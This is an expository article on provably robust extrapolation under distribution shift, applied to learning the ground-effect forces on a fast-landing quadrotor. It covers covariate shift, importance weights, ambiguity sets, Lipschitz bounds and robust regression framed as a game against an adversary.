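# Provably robust extrapolation under distribution shift, and its use in agile robotic control

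## The problem: a learned model that must be trusted outside its training data

Provably robust extrapolation is a branch of machine learning that aims to prove an upper bound on a model's errors on inputs that its training data cover thinly or not at all, and to state the assumptions the proof needs. Agile robotic control is a natural application because a fast robot reaches states that nobody has recorded, and an error there can wreck the robot before anyone has the data to correct the model.

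### A drone that has to land fast

A quadrotor hovering 1.5 m above the floor has to descend quickly. We know its weight and the thrust its rotors produce at each speed in open air. Near the floor, the rotors also produce extra lift, called the ground effect, because the floor deflects the air they push down and the pressure under the craft rises. In *Ground-Effect-Aware Modeling and Control for Multicopters*, Yang, Chai and colleagues (2025) fixed a quadrotor to a force sensor above a movable board and found that the thrust coefficient (thrust per squared rotor speed) changed by around 30% near the board.

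A classical formula for a single propeller near the ground multiplies the open-air thrust by 1/(1 − (D/8z)²), where D is the rotor's diameter and z its height. The gain is under 2% at a height of one diameter, 7% at half a diameter and 33% at a quarter, so most of the effect occurs in the last few centimetres. With several rotors, the formula needs a tuned correction factor, and it holds for steady airflow, which a landing drone does not have. Drag changes near the ground as well. From the lower thrust there, the standard drag model predicts that drag on the rotors at 0.1 m is about 5% below its value at 2 m. Yang and colleagues measured a drop of nearly 40% and could not explain it.

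Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, put everything the known physics misses into one term. For vertical motion their model is

m·a + m·g − c_T·u² = d(h, v)

Here m is the drone's mass, a its vertical acceleration, g gravity, u the rotor speed and c_T the thrust coefficient, so c_T·u² is the thrust expected in open air. The left side is the *nominal model*, the known physics of the robot. The right side, d, is the *residual dynamics*, the remaining force, which depends on the height h and the vertical velocity v (negative on the way down). The safety rule applies only at touchdown (h = 0), when v must be above −1 m/s to avoid a crash.

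Instruments can measure everything on the left side, so a flight log yields values of d, and a neural network can learn to predict them. *Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) did this with a 1.47 kg drone. A pilot flew it by hand for 350 seconds, the first 250 at heights between 0.05 and 1.5 m, and the team trained a network on the forces computed from the log. In flight, the controller subtracted the predicted force from the rotor force it commanded. A conventional controller without the network left the drone about 0.13 m off its target height on landing, and adding the network reduced this error to zero.

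The pilot's vertical speeds, however, ran from −1 to 1 m/s, so the training set contained none of the speeds between −2 and −1 m/s that a fast landing passes through. The network still produces an output at those speeds. It consists of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, and the output of such a network changes linearly far from the data. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) also reports this known failure for its own networks.

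The real aerodynamic force need not follow the same straight line. Yang and colleagues note that in fast forward flight near the ground, part of the air cushion escapes and the extra lift shrinks. In fast vertical descent, a rotor can sink into its own wake and enter the vortex ring state, where thrust begins to fluctuate. In *Optimal-time Quadcopter Descent Trajectories Avoiding the Vortex Ring and Autorotation States*, Talaeizadeh, Antunes and colleagues (2019) mapped this region for small rotors in a wind tunnel and marked as forbidden any descent in which thrust varied by 10% or more. The region's boundary scales with the speed at which the rotor drives air downward in hover, which is about 8 m/s for the example rotor in their calculations. A landing at 2 m/s may well stay clear of the region, and its boundary would not be apparent from logs of such slow flights.

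Shi and colleagues were more hopeful about their own network. They limited how steeply its output can change and reported that it then generalised to speeds they had not flown. Their evidence for that range is a map of predicted forces, which looks smooth and has the expected trends but includes no measured forces for comparison.

### Why a good test score does not settle it

The usual way to judge a learned model is to hold back part of the data and measure the error on it. Statistical learning theory supports this practice with proofs that, roughly, the average error on new data is at most the sum of the average error on the training data, a term for the model's flexibility, and a term that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in their review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, that such proofs typically require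 the new data to follow the same distribution as the training data. For the drone, the new data would have to come from more flights like the pilot's.

A small average error can also hide large errors in rare conditions. Suppose that 1% of the logged samples come from quick descents close to the floor, and that the model is wrong by 3 N there and perfect everywhere else. Its mean squared error is then 0.01 × 9 = 0.09 N², or a root-mean-square error of 0.3 N on a drone that weighs 14.4 N. The model would pass a test of average error on held-back data. But if the controller reduces thrust by 3 N to compensate for predicted lift that is not there, the drone accelerates downward by an extra 2 m/s². After a quarter of a second without correction, it is falling 0.5 m/s faster than planned, which is half of what the safety rule allows at touchdown.

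### Shift, support and extrapolation

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Examples include landing faster than in training, landing on grass after training on a hard floor, and flying with a chipped propeller.

When the drone only lands faster, it encounters some heights and speeds more often and others less often, but the force at a given height and speed stays the same. This is *covariate shift*, a change in how often inputs occur but not in the relation between input and output. A robot's inputs are its states and, in some versions, also its control commands, as in *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization for Safe Exploration and Learning of Nonlinear Systems* (2020). Grass or a chipped propeller changes the force at the same height and speed, so a proof that assumes covariate shift no longer applies.

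The *source distribution* is the distribution of the training inputs, here the heights and speeds in the pilot's log. The *target distribution* is the distribution of inputs in use, here the heights and speeds along a proposed fast landing. The *support ratio* r(x) is the source density at a point x divided by the target density there, and it is near zero where training data are sparse. The *importance weight* w(x) is 1/r(x), and W is its largest value over all x. The shares below are invented to illustrate these quantities.

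| Region | Share of pilot's log | Share of fast landing | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 m | 79% | 55% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Below 0.5 m, descent slower than 0.5 m/s | 20% | 10% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Below 0.5 m, descent at 0.5 to 1 m/s | 1% | 20% | 0.05 | 20 |
| Below 0.5 m, descent at 1 to 2 m/s | 0% | 15% | 0 | infinite |

The conditions in which the model was wrong by 3 N make up 1% of the log but a fifth of the fast landing. They add 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 N² to the mean squared error over the landing, compared with 0.09 N² in the log. The ratio of these two numbers, twenty, is the weight in that row. The bottom row has no such weight because the log contains no data from those conditions.

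*Extrapolation* covers both of these rows. In the weak sense it means prediction where training data are thin, as for descents at 0.5 to 1 m/s, and in the strict sense it means prediction where they are absent, as for anything faster. Engelke and colleagues make a similar distinction between a point outside the support of the training distribution (the set of inputs that distribution can produce) and a point inside it that has few samples nearby. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) instead applies the word to any point outside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. With many input variables, almost every new point lies outside that hull even when the distribution hasn't shifted, so the hull helps little in deciding where a guarantee is at risk.

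Strict extrapolation is much harder. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, predictions outside the support can be arbitrarily wrong. General theorems about shift help only a little. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) describe the usual kind, which adds to the ordinary error a penalty for the distance between source and target. Collecting more data does not remove this penalty, so the result is informative only for small shifts.

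Under a stronger assumption, Adcock and colleagues also prove that the error keeps shrinking as data grow, even when every test point lies outside the training range. They assume the function is holomorphic, which means it is so smooth that a power series describes it around every point. The guarantee holds up to a distance that depends on how smooth the function is. It is not obvious that such a function can describe the turbulent air under a landing drone, so the remaining work is to find an assumption that is strong enough to support a proof and still believable for the robot at hand.

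### What a guarantee consists of

A guarantee, in this field, is a statement that a conclusion holds with at least a given probability if certain premises are true. Liu and colleagues prove one for the landing problem. They assume, among other things, that the training samples are independent draws from the source distribution, that only the frequency of the inputs has shifted, and that W is finite. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the model's mean squared error over the target distribution is at most W times a quantity that depends on the source data and the type of model. The user picks δ.

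The probability refers to the random draw of training data. With δ = 0.05, if many teams each recorded their own flights in the same way and computed their own limit, the limit would be correct for at least 95% of the teams. This does not mean that 95 landings in 100 are safe.

The premise of independence fails for the *Neural Lander* data, which come from one continuous flight with the drone's position and speed recorded 100 times a second. At 1 m/s the drone moves a centimetre between records, so neighbouring samples are nearly identical. The model may still be good, but the stated probability no longer follows from the proof. The premise that W is finite also fails once the target includes the bottom row of the table. For that case Liu and colleagues give a second bound, on the largest error within a set distance of the training data. It relies on a *Lipschitz constant*, the most a function's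 output can change per unit change in its input, so using the bound requires knowing how abruptly the ground effect can vary.

A guarantee can also be correct but useless. A proven bound of 15 N on the force error exceeds the drone's weight, so no controller could use it to plan a landing. The amount by which an error bound exceeds the actual error is called its *conservativeness*.

### Where the method comes from

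The research behind this guarantee began with classification, the task of assigning labels. In *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias* (2014), Liu and Ziebart studied the case where training examples come from an unrepresentative part of the population, such as people who answer a survey. The standard remedy was to multiply each training example's error by its importance weight. This works with unlimited data, provided the source covers the target. With a limited sample, a few examples with very large weights dominate the fit, so the fitted model varies greatly from one sample to the next, and its predictions are often far too confident.

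Liu and Ziebart instead fitted a classifier against the worst-case relation between inputs and labels that matches the training statistics. Where there are no training data, the classifier gives every label the same probability. As Liu's project summary *Distributionally Robust Learning under Covariate Shift* explains, an imagined adversary chooses the outputs in this method, whereas in much other work on robustness the adversary tampers with the inputs.

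Two years later, *Robust Covariate Shift Regression* (2016), which the pair wrote with Xiangli Chen and Mathew Monfort, extended the idea from predicting labels to predicting numbers. A force can take any value, so the model can't fall back on treating every answer as equally likely. Where there are no data, it instead returns to a *base distribution* with mean μ_0 and standard deviation σ_0. Liu and colleagues later set these to 0 and 1 for the landing drone. Far from the data, the model therefore predicts no residual force, which is the nominal physics, with a wide margin of error.

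Anqi Liu brought this work to robots at the California Institute of Technology, together with several members of the *Neural Lander* team. They posted their paper in June 2019 and formally published it in 2020. Its drone landed only in simulation, and the simulated ground effect was itself a network trained on real flights from the *Neural Lander* work. If those flights were the pilot's 350 seconds, then the "true" force in the experiment was also an extrapolation below −1 m/s. In February 2021 Liu presented the whole programme at the University of Chicago under the name "provably robust extrapolation". In the talk's abstract (Liu, 2021, in *Towards Trustworthy AI*), Liu promises predictions that are "appropriately conservative yet still accurate" and lists agile robotic control among the applications.

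Getting from there to a drone that lands fast takes several steps, most of which depend on the one before. An engineer first states the shift and the assumption that makes a proof possible, then fits the worst-case predictor and decides how cautious it should be. The predictor gives a bound on the model's error away from the data. The engineer expresses that bound as a single number, e_m, the largest model error the controller is designed to withstand, and uses it to calculate how far the real landing can stray from the planned one. The drone can then try somewhat faster landings and record them. A new controller based on these data takes the drone to new states, so the engineer has to recalibrate the bound. After that, the engineer flies the drone on real hardware and checks whether the claimed guarantee holds there.

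## Stating the shift and the assumption that makes a guarantee possible

### Why data alone guarantee nothing

The pilot's log contains no descent faster than 1 m/s, so it does not constrain the force at 1.5 m/s. A curve can pass through every logged point and then rise, fall or level off at higher speeds. In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) note that even an easier task, estimating only the average of an unknown function over the target distribution, is impossible if source and target have no inputs in common. Knowing both distributions exactly does not help.

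More samples from the same speeds help very little. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares sin x with a polynomial that differs from it by less than 1.1% between −π and π but separates from it rapidly outside that range. The paper then proves a limit on how reliably samples can distinguish such candidates. Suppose two candidates differ by a root-mean-square amount ε over the training range, and n independent samples carry Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. No test on those samples can guarantee picking the right candidate with probability above Φ(√n·ε/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two force laws differ by 0.002 N over the logged speeds and the noise is 0.5 N, ten thousand samples guarantee at most a 58% chance of picking the right one, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The limit also applies to cross-validation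 and held-out error, since both are tests on these samples.

Samples from just past the edge are far more informative, but collecting them requires flying there. If the two laws diverge by 2 N for every 1 m/s past the edge, a second formula in the same paper gives a probability of about 99% that a hundred samples spread between 1 and 1.2 m/s identify the right one.

### The smallest case

Before that flight, a guarantee requires limiting the candidate force laws. Suppose the engineer knows that the force has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so that at a fixed height it changes by at most 2 N for each 1 m/s change in descent speed. The nearest data point is a descent at 1 m/s with an exact reading of y, and the query is at 1.2 m/s, 0.2 m/s away. One permitted force law gives y + 0.4 N at the query and another gives y − 0.4 N. Both fit the log, so any method makes the same prediction whichever law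 is true. Since the two values are 0.8 N apart, that prediction misses one of them by at least 0.4 N. Predicting y keeps the worst-case error to 0.4 N, so no method can guarantee a smaller error.

Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, prove the general version. For functions with Lipschitz constant 1, the smallest possible worst-case error at a point equals the distance from that point to the nearest data point, and for other constants the error scales in proportion. Their proof uses a "fooling function", which is zero at every data point and rises between them as steeply as the Lipschitz constant allows. No method can distinguish this function from its negative, because both are zero at every data point.

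Between data points, a pair of readings can sometimes give a tighter bound than this. If two readings lie 0.5 apart and differ by 1 N, only a straight line can join them without exceeding the allowed slope, so the force in between is known exactly. This can't happen past the edge of the data, because readings further inside the log never narrow the range allowed by the nearest one. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (2012) similarly finds that, with several inputs, the largest gap between observations matters rather than their number. At 2 m/s, the same constant allows an error of 2 N, or 14% of the drone's weight, however long the pilot flew.

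The bound is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the constant. Krieg and Ullrich equate prior knowledge with the set of permitted functions, and the worst error over that set is the best bound anyone can guarantee. There are other ways to choose the set. Engelke and colleagues note that earlier approaches typically require data from the target distribution, assume that the target's support lies inside the source's, or assume a causal structure.

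### Covariate shift with bounded weights

The most common assumption is that the average output at each input is the same in source and target, and that W, the largest value of the importance weight w(x), is finite. An engineer can then use source data in place of target data, because the source average of w(x)·f(x) equals the target average of f(x). The assumption rules out any target distribution that includes inputs where the source density is zero, because there are no source samples there to reweight.

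The fast landing in the earlier table does so. If the engineer caps the descent at 1 m/s, quick descents near the floor make up 24% of the landing but still 1% of the log, so W is about 24.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, give the guarantee that ordinary least squares earns under this assumption. They consider a finite collection F of bounded models, at least one of which lies within ε of the true function everywhere. With probability at least 1 − δ over n independent samples, the mean squared error on the target is at most a constant times

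W·ε² + W·log(|F|/δ)/n

The second term shrinks slowly as data accumulate. With W at 24, ten thousand samples have the effect of about 400. The first term does not shrink. If the best available model is within 0.1 N of the true force everywhere, its mean squared error is at most 0.01 N². Even with unlimited data, least squares can still choose a model with a mean squared error of 0.24 N², or 0.49 N root-mean-square. The proof gives an example with two models that have practically the same error on the log. One model's error is spread evenly, while the other's is concentrated in a region that is rare in the log but that the target visits often. Least squares may pick the second model.

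Amortila and colleagues also found a method that removes W from the first term, which becomes 17ε². It compares each pair of models only at points where their predictions differ by more than a threshold, and picks the model that does best in its worst comparison. Many tiny gains can then no longer offset a large error in a rare region. For the capped landing, 17 is hardly better than 24, but removing W would matter a great deal if W were 1,000. The method also seems to need too much computation to be of much use yet for a neural network.

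Real logs often thin out gradually and have no largest weight. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) calls this quite common, while *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes a bounded ratio or an exactly known one. The bound can be relaxed. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) describes earlier results in which a finite average of the squared weight is enough for one family of kernel methods, provided the user truncates the largest weights. Adil and Błasiok allow weights above a cap on a small share of the target, and the error of their estimated average is then of the order of that share. These results help where data are thin, but not in the 15% of the uncapped landing that has no data.

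An engineer can justify assuming bounded weights when the vehicle and its surroundings have not changed and the planned flight stays within the region covered by the logged states. The planner can enforce the second condition by rejecting any trajectory that leaves that region.

### Ambiguity sets

If the engineer doesn't know the target distribution well enough to compute weights, they can instead specify an *ambiguity set*, a set of distributions for which the guarantee must hold. This set usually includes every distribution within some distance of the source. The choice of distance measure determines which distributions the set can contain.

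An *f-divergence* compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities. For source density p and target density q, it is the sum or integral over x of p(x)·f(q(x)/p(x)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses f(t) = t·log t − t + 1, and the chi-squared divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)². Zhou and Liu (2026) show in *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* that if the chi-squared divergence between target and source is at most c, the average loss on the target is at most the average loss on the source plus √c times the standard deviation of the loss on the source.

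The capped landing is at a chi-squared distance of about 5.1 from the log. The model that errs by 3 N in quick descents has an average squared error of 0.09 N² in the log, with a standard deviation of 0.90 N². Its average squared error during the landing is therefore at most 0.09 + √5.1 × 0.90, or about 2.1 N². The true error is also about 2.1 N², because almost all the probability that shifts between the log and the landing moves to conditions where the model fails.

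This protection requires more data. In Zhou and Liu's analysis of the chi-squared case, the bound on the excess worst-case loss shrinks as n^(−1/4) with n samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. The same family includes bounded weights as a limiting case. If no weight may exceed W, the worst average loss is the average over the fraction 1/W of the training data with the highest loss.

Partial knowledge of the target can make the ambiguity set more realistic. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, call learning under an arbitrary unknown shift hopeless in general. They assume that certain averages under the target distribution lie in a known range. For the drone, one of these could be the average descent speed of the planned landing. Among the distributions that meet this condition, they take the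 one closest to the source and build the ambiguity set around it.

Standard f-divergence sets fail at inputs with no training data. As p(x) approaches zero with q(x) fixed, the term p(x)·f(q(x)/p(x)) approaches q(x) times the limit of f(t)/t as t goes to infinity. For Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared that limit is infinite, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out, so no set of finite radius includes the uncapped landing.

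The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) lists exceptions in which f grows only in proportion to t. One is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The uncapped landing is within 0.34 of the log in total variation, so a set of that radius includes it. But the set also includes distributions that put a third of their probability wherever the model is worst. The data place no limit on how bad the model is there, so the set gives no useful guarantee.

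The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the smallest possible total, over all ways of turning one into the other, of the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Moving 15% of the states by 0.5 m/s adds 0.075 m/s to this total, whether or not the log has data at the destination. A ball of any positive radius therefore includes distributions with some probability at any given point, as *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes.

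A Lipschitz constant again turns this reach into a guarantee. If the true force and the model's prediction each change by at most 2 N per 1 m/s, the error changes by at most 4 N per 1 m/s, so the move raises the average error by at most 4 × 0.075 = 0.3 N. This bound applies to the average over the whole landing, and the error may have risen by as much as 2 N in the 15% that moved.

The radius is hard to choose. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) describes how a radius of zero leaves only the training data, while a large enough one includes every possible state, which is plain worst-case design. The distance also grows with the number of inputs. In the setting Adcock and colleagues consider, where the target range is longer than the training range by a fraction δ in each of d inputs, the distance is roughly δ√d. Measuring distance also requires deciding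 how many metres of height count as much as 1 m/s of speed.

Wasserstein balls also have the practical advantage that they can overlap when their centers have different supports, whereas standard f-divergence balls cannot. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses this to narrow its ambiguity set to the intersection of balls around two estimates of the target. A Wasserstein set is easiest to justify when the shift is a modest displacement, such as a slightly faster descent or a small sensor bias.

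### Smoothness and known form

A Lipschitz bound applies directly to the force and needs no distribution, but a single constant has to hold even where the force changes most steeply. By the classical formula for a single rotor, lift changes about 110 times as steeply with height at a quarter of a rotor diameter above the ground as at a full diameter. A constant valid at touchdown is therefore extremely loose higher up, and separate constants for separate zones would be more useful. The evidence for the constant should come from outside the log, for instance from a force sensor under a mounted drone, because a slope estimated at slow speeds applies only to those speeds.

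A stronger smoothness assumption gives a tighter error bound when gaps are small. Krieg and Ullrich show that if the second derivative is also bounded, the worst-case error scales with the square of the largest gap.

Another option is to assume that the function has a bounded norm in a *kernel space*. A kernel scores how similar two inputs are, and the space contains functions built from those scores. The norm grows with a function's size and roughness. If the norm is at most M and no input's similarity score with itself exceeds 1, the function's magnitude cannot exceed M anywhere. With a bell-shaped kernel, the worst-case error grows with distance from the data and levels off at M. The bound holds at every state, but far from the data it is useful only if an error of M is tolerable. M also has no direct physical meaning, so it is harder to justify than a limit on slope.

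Knowing the form of the function allows the furthest extrapolation. Aguilar and colleagues drew noisy samples of y = x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested predictions up to 10. A straight-line fit to the logarithms of both x and y, which is the right form, had an error of 3.2%. A fit that assumed exponential growth also had an error of 3.2% inside the training range, but its error exceeded 9,999% outside it. Aerodynamics supplies some known forms, such as drag that grows with the square of speed. These hold only while the flow regime stays the same, and it changes when a drone sinks into its own wake.

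An assumed functional form can also fill in combinations of inputs missing from the training data. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses training data in which only one input varies at a time to predict for all combinations. A comparable drone log would contain hovering at every height and descents at every speed well above the floor, but no fast descents near the floor. The model assumes that the inputs act through nonlinear functions of weighted sums, with the noise inside those functions. This assumption would need checking for a drone, because the ground effect may depend on speed in some other way.

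Analytic functions, the smooth kind that Adcock and colleagues assume, are a special case because two of them that agree across the training range agree everywhere in a connected region. *ANGLE* (2026) bases its extrapolation on this fact. Exact agreement is impossible with noisy data, though, and small errors can grow rapidly outside the training range. For example, if a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to speeds between −1 and 1 m/s has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 N there, its error can reach 0.2 N at 1.2 m/s and 6 N at 2 m/s.

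Adcock and colleagues control this growth by restricting which polynomials the fit may use. They draw m samples uniformly from a box and bound the error over a larger box. With high probability, the largest error anywhere in the larger box is at most a constant times

(m/log⁴ m)^(1−1/p) + ‖e‖/log² m

Here p lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for smoother functions, and ‖e‖ is the square root of the summed squared noise. The theorem needs no density ratio and covers every target distribution inside the larger box, though the size of that box depends on the function's smoothness. With ordinary sensor noise, ‖e‖ grows as √m, so the second term eventually increases with more data, which makes the theorem better suited to nearly exact simulations than to flight logs.

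### When covariate shift holds for a robot

The force on a drone depends on more than height and speed. If the drone picks up a 0.2 kg payload and the nominal model keeps the old mass, the residual force drops by about 2 N at every height and speed. If wear cuts every rotor's thrust by 5%, the residual force in hover drops by about 0.7 N. Wind changes the airflow through the rotors and the cushion of air beneath them. In each case, as with the chipped propeller, the covariate shift assumption fails, and no reweighting of the old log can correct for the change.

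The controller can break the assumption too. At a height of a quarter of a rotor diameter, the classical formula adds a third to the open-air thrust. A drone producing 14.4 N gains 4.8 N, while one braking with 21.6 N gains 7.2 N, even at the same height and speed. A new controller that brakes harder therefore changes the average force at a given (h, v), so the assumption fails unless rotor speed is also an input.

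The general condition is that anything that affects the force must either be an input or keep the same distribution at each value of the inputs. Battery charge may meet this condition if every flight follows the same schedule, but may stop doing so when the schedule changes.

Making the variable an input formally restores the assumption, but the data may not cover the variable's new values. If every logged flight had the same mass, a new mass has zero source density, and the problem becomes strict extrapolation instead of a changed relation. The remaining options are to log flights with several payloads or to use a known law. The law is easy to apply for mass, since weighing the payload and correcting m in the nominal model accounts for the payload's weight and inertia. Similarly, a hover test can update the thrust coefficient of worn rotors. Gusts are harder to handle because the drone rarely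 measures the air around it.

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) also describes *label shift*, in which the frequencies of the outputs change but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. This assumption fits diagnosis, where a disease (the output) causes its symptoms (the inputs), but it seldom fits a drone, whose state and commands (the inputs) determine the force (the output).

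The table matches the shifts a landing drone may meet with assumptions that can support a guarantee.

| Shift | Usable assumption | What the engineer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Logged states in new, known proportions | Covariate shift with bounded weights | The weights, and evidence that the physics is unchanged |
| Logged states in unknown proportions | f-divergence set | A radius large enough for the planned flights |
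| States slightly beyond the log | Lipschitz bound, alone or with a Wasserstein set | A constant measured outside the log |
| States far beyond the log | Known physical form, or analytic smoothness | Evidence that the form holds there, and low noise |
| New payload or worn rotors | Covariate shift with the variable as an input, or a corrected nominal model | Data at several values, or a known law and a measurement |
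| Unmeasured wind or a new surface | None of the above without new data | A separate limit on how much the force can change |

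## Fitting a predictor against the worst case the data allow

After assuming covariate shift, the engineer fits the force model. Unlike ordinary regression, robust regression uses the support ratio r(x) in every prediction.

### A game between a predictor and an adversary

The model outputs a probability distribution P(y|x) for the force y at the state x, instead of a single number. Its *log loss* on a measured force is −log P(y|x), which increases as the probability density the model gave that force decreases.

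Forces measured along the fast landing would make training easy, but nobody has flown it yet. Robust regression therefore considers every relation between state and force that is compatible with the log and prepares for the worst of them. Liu and colleagues set this up as a game between two imaginary players. The predictor picks P(y|x), and the adversary picks Q(y|x), the distribution that generates the forces. The predictor minimises, and the adversary maximises, the relative log loss

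E_t[log P_0(y|x) − log P(y|x)]

P_0 is the base distribution, and E_t is the average over states from the target distribution and forces from Q. The loss is negative when P predicts better than P_0. Setting P = P_0 gives zero loss in every case, so the best choice of P has a worst-case loss of at most zero.

If the adversary could choose any Q, the predictor could do no better than P_0. The training data limit the choice through the constraint

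|E_s[Φ(x, y)] − c| ≤ λ

E_s is the average over states from the source distribution and forces from Q. Φ is a list of statistics, c holds their averages in the log, and λ is the slack. For regression, Φ contains y² and the product of y with each feature φ(x) of the state. If the features are the constant 1, the height and the speed, Q has to reproduce the log's averages of force, squared force, force times height, and force times speed.

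The constraints include slack because averages from a finite log are inexact. With 100 independent readings that scatter by 1 N, the average force is typically off by about 0.1 N, so λ should be at least that large. Liu and Ziebart note that standard bounds on sampling error can be used to choose λ. For the pilot's log, with its near-duplicate records, λ should be larger still. If λ is so large that P_0 itself meets the constraints, the fitted model is P_0 everywhere.

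### Why r appears in the solution

The loss is convex in P and linear in Q, so under mild conditions the outcome is the same whichever player moves first. If the adversary moves first, the predictor's best reply is P = Q, because predicting the true distribution minimises average log loss. The loss then equals minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P_0 over the target, so the adversary maximises it by keeping Q as close to P_0 as the constraints permit.

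The divergence is an average over target states, while the constraints are averages over source states. In the earlier table, descents near the floor at 0.5 to 1 m/s make up 1% of the log and 20% of the fast landing, and slower descents there make up 20% of the log and 10% of the landing. Suppose that P_0 is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 N, and that the constraints require Q's average force over the log to be 0.01 N higher. Adding 1 N in the quick descents or 0.05 N in the slow ones would meet this requirement. Raising the Gaussian's mean by δ in one region adds δ²/2 times that region's share of the landing to the divergence, so the first option adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second adds 0.1 × 0.00125 = 0.000125. If the mean shifts in both regions, the divergence is smallest when each shift is proportional to the region's r. The mean for the slow descents, with r = 2, then shifts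 40 times as far as the mean for the quick ones, with r = 0.05.

The general derivation, which Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, set out in full, uses Lagrange multipliers θ, one for each statistic. Leaving the slack aside for now, the adversary looks for the stationary point of

E_t[log(Q(y|x)/P_0(y|x))] + θ·(E_s[Φ(x, y)] − c)

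Let s(x) and t(x) be the source and target densities. At a given x, the first term has weight t(x) and the second has weight s(x). Setting the derivative with respect to Q(y|x) to zero gives

t(x)·[log(Q(y|x)/P_0(y|x)) + 1] + s(x)·θ·Φ(x, y) + k(x) = 0

where k(x) keeps the total probability at 1. Dividing by t(x) turns s(x)/t(x) into r(x), and solving for Q, which equals P, gives

P(y|x) = P_0(y|x)·exp(−r(x)·θ·Φ(x, y)) / Z(x)

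Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities at x add up to 1. Where r is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the prediction is P_0. (Liu and colleagues leave out the minus sign, which only reverses the sign of θ.)

With this P, the relative log loss is E_t[r(x)·θ·Φ + log Z(x)]. Because t(x)·r(x) = s(x), the first term equals θ·E_s[Φ], which the constraints fix at θ·c. The loss is therefore the same for every Q that matches the statistics exactly, and it is never above zero. If the true force law is one of these Q, the model predicts the landing at least as well as P_0 on average.

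The usefulness of that guarantee depends on how accurate P_0 is. Where r is zero, the model and P_0 are identical, so the relative loss is zero even if both are badly wrong, as they would be if the true force were 5 N and P_0 had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 N.

### Fitting θ without forces from the landing

The best θ minimises the log loss over the target, which seems to require forces from the landing. Its gradient does not. The loss above is θ·c + E_t[log Z(x)], and the derivative of log Z(x) with respect to θ is −r(x) times the model's average of Φ at x. Multiplying by r turns the average over the target into an average over the source, so the gradient is

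c − E_s[Φ(x, y)], with y now drawn from the model P

Both terms come from the log. The first is the average of the measured statistics, and the second is the model's average prediction of them at the logged states. Training adjusts θ until the two agree. The slack adds a penalty proportional to the size of θ, which keeps the model closer to P_0 and lets training stop once the averages agree to within λ. The loss is convex in θ, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

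The landing still affects the fit through r(x), which the engineer has to estimate at every logged state. Estimating r(x) requires knowing which states the drone will pass through, but not the forces that will act on it there.

### The Gaussian case

If P_0 is Gaussian with mean μ_0 and standard deviation σ_0, the exponential multiplies it by another quadratic expression in y, and the result is again Gaussian. Write θ_y for the multiplier of y² and 2θ_φ for the multipliers of y·φ(x). Collecting the terms in y² and y gives

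σ²(x) = 1 / (2·r(x)·θ_y + 1/σ_0²)

μ(x) = σ²(x)·(−2·r(x)·θ_φ·φ(x) + μ_0/σ_0²)

The second formula is easier to read with m(x) = −θ_φ·φ(x)/θ_y, the mean that the model approaches when support is plentiful (r(x) is large). Then μ(x) is a weighted average of m(x) and μ_0, with weights 2·r(x)·θ_y and 1/σ_0² respectively. As r(x) falls, the mean moves from m(x) towards μ_0 and the standard deviation increases towards σ_0.

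Take σ_0 = 1 N, μ_0 = 0, θ_y = 10 and a well-supported prediction m of 2 N.

| r | Weight on m | Mean (N) | Standard deviation (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 1.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 17% | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The row for r = 0.05 corresponds to the quick descents near the floor, where the model weights the log and the base equally. The table also shows that caution can make the model's predictions less accurate. If the true force at r = 0.01 is 2 N, the model's mean is 1.67 N too low, or 1.8 of its standard deviations.

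Without a base distribution, the term 1/σ_0² would disappear and the variance would be 1/(2·r·θ_y), which is infinite where r is zero. σ_0 therefore determines how much uncertainty the model predicts where there is no flight data.

The same formulas describe an engineer who starts from the belief P_0 and then takes r readings with a noise variance of 1/(2θ_y). But r is a ratio of densities rather than a count, so repeating the pilot's flights ten times would leave it unchanged. With θ_y still at 10, the standard deviation at r = 0.01 would stay at 0.91 N. To reduce it, the pilot has to fly differently, or the planner has to choose a landing that spends less time in that region.

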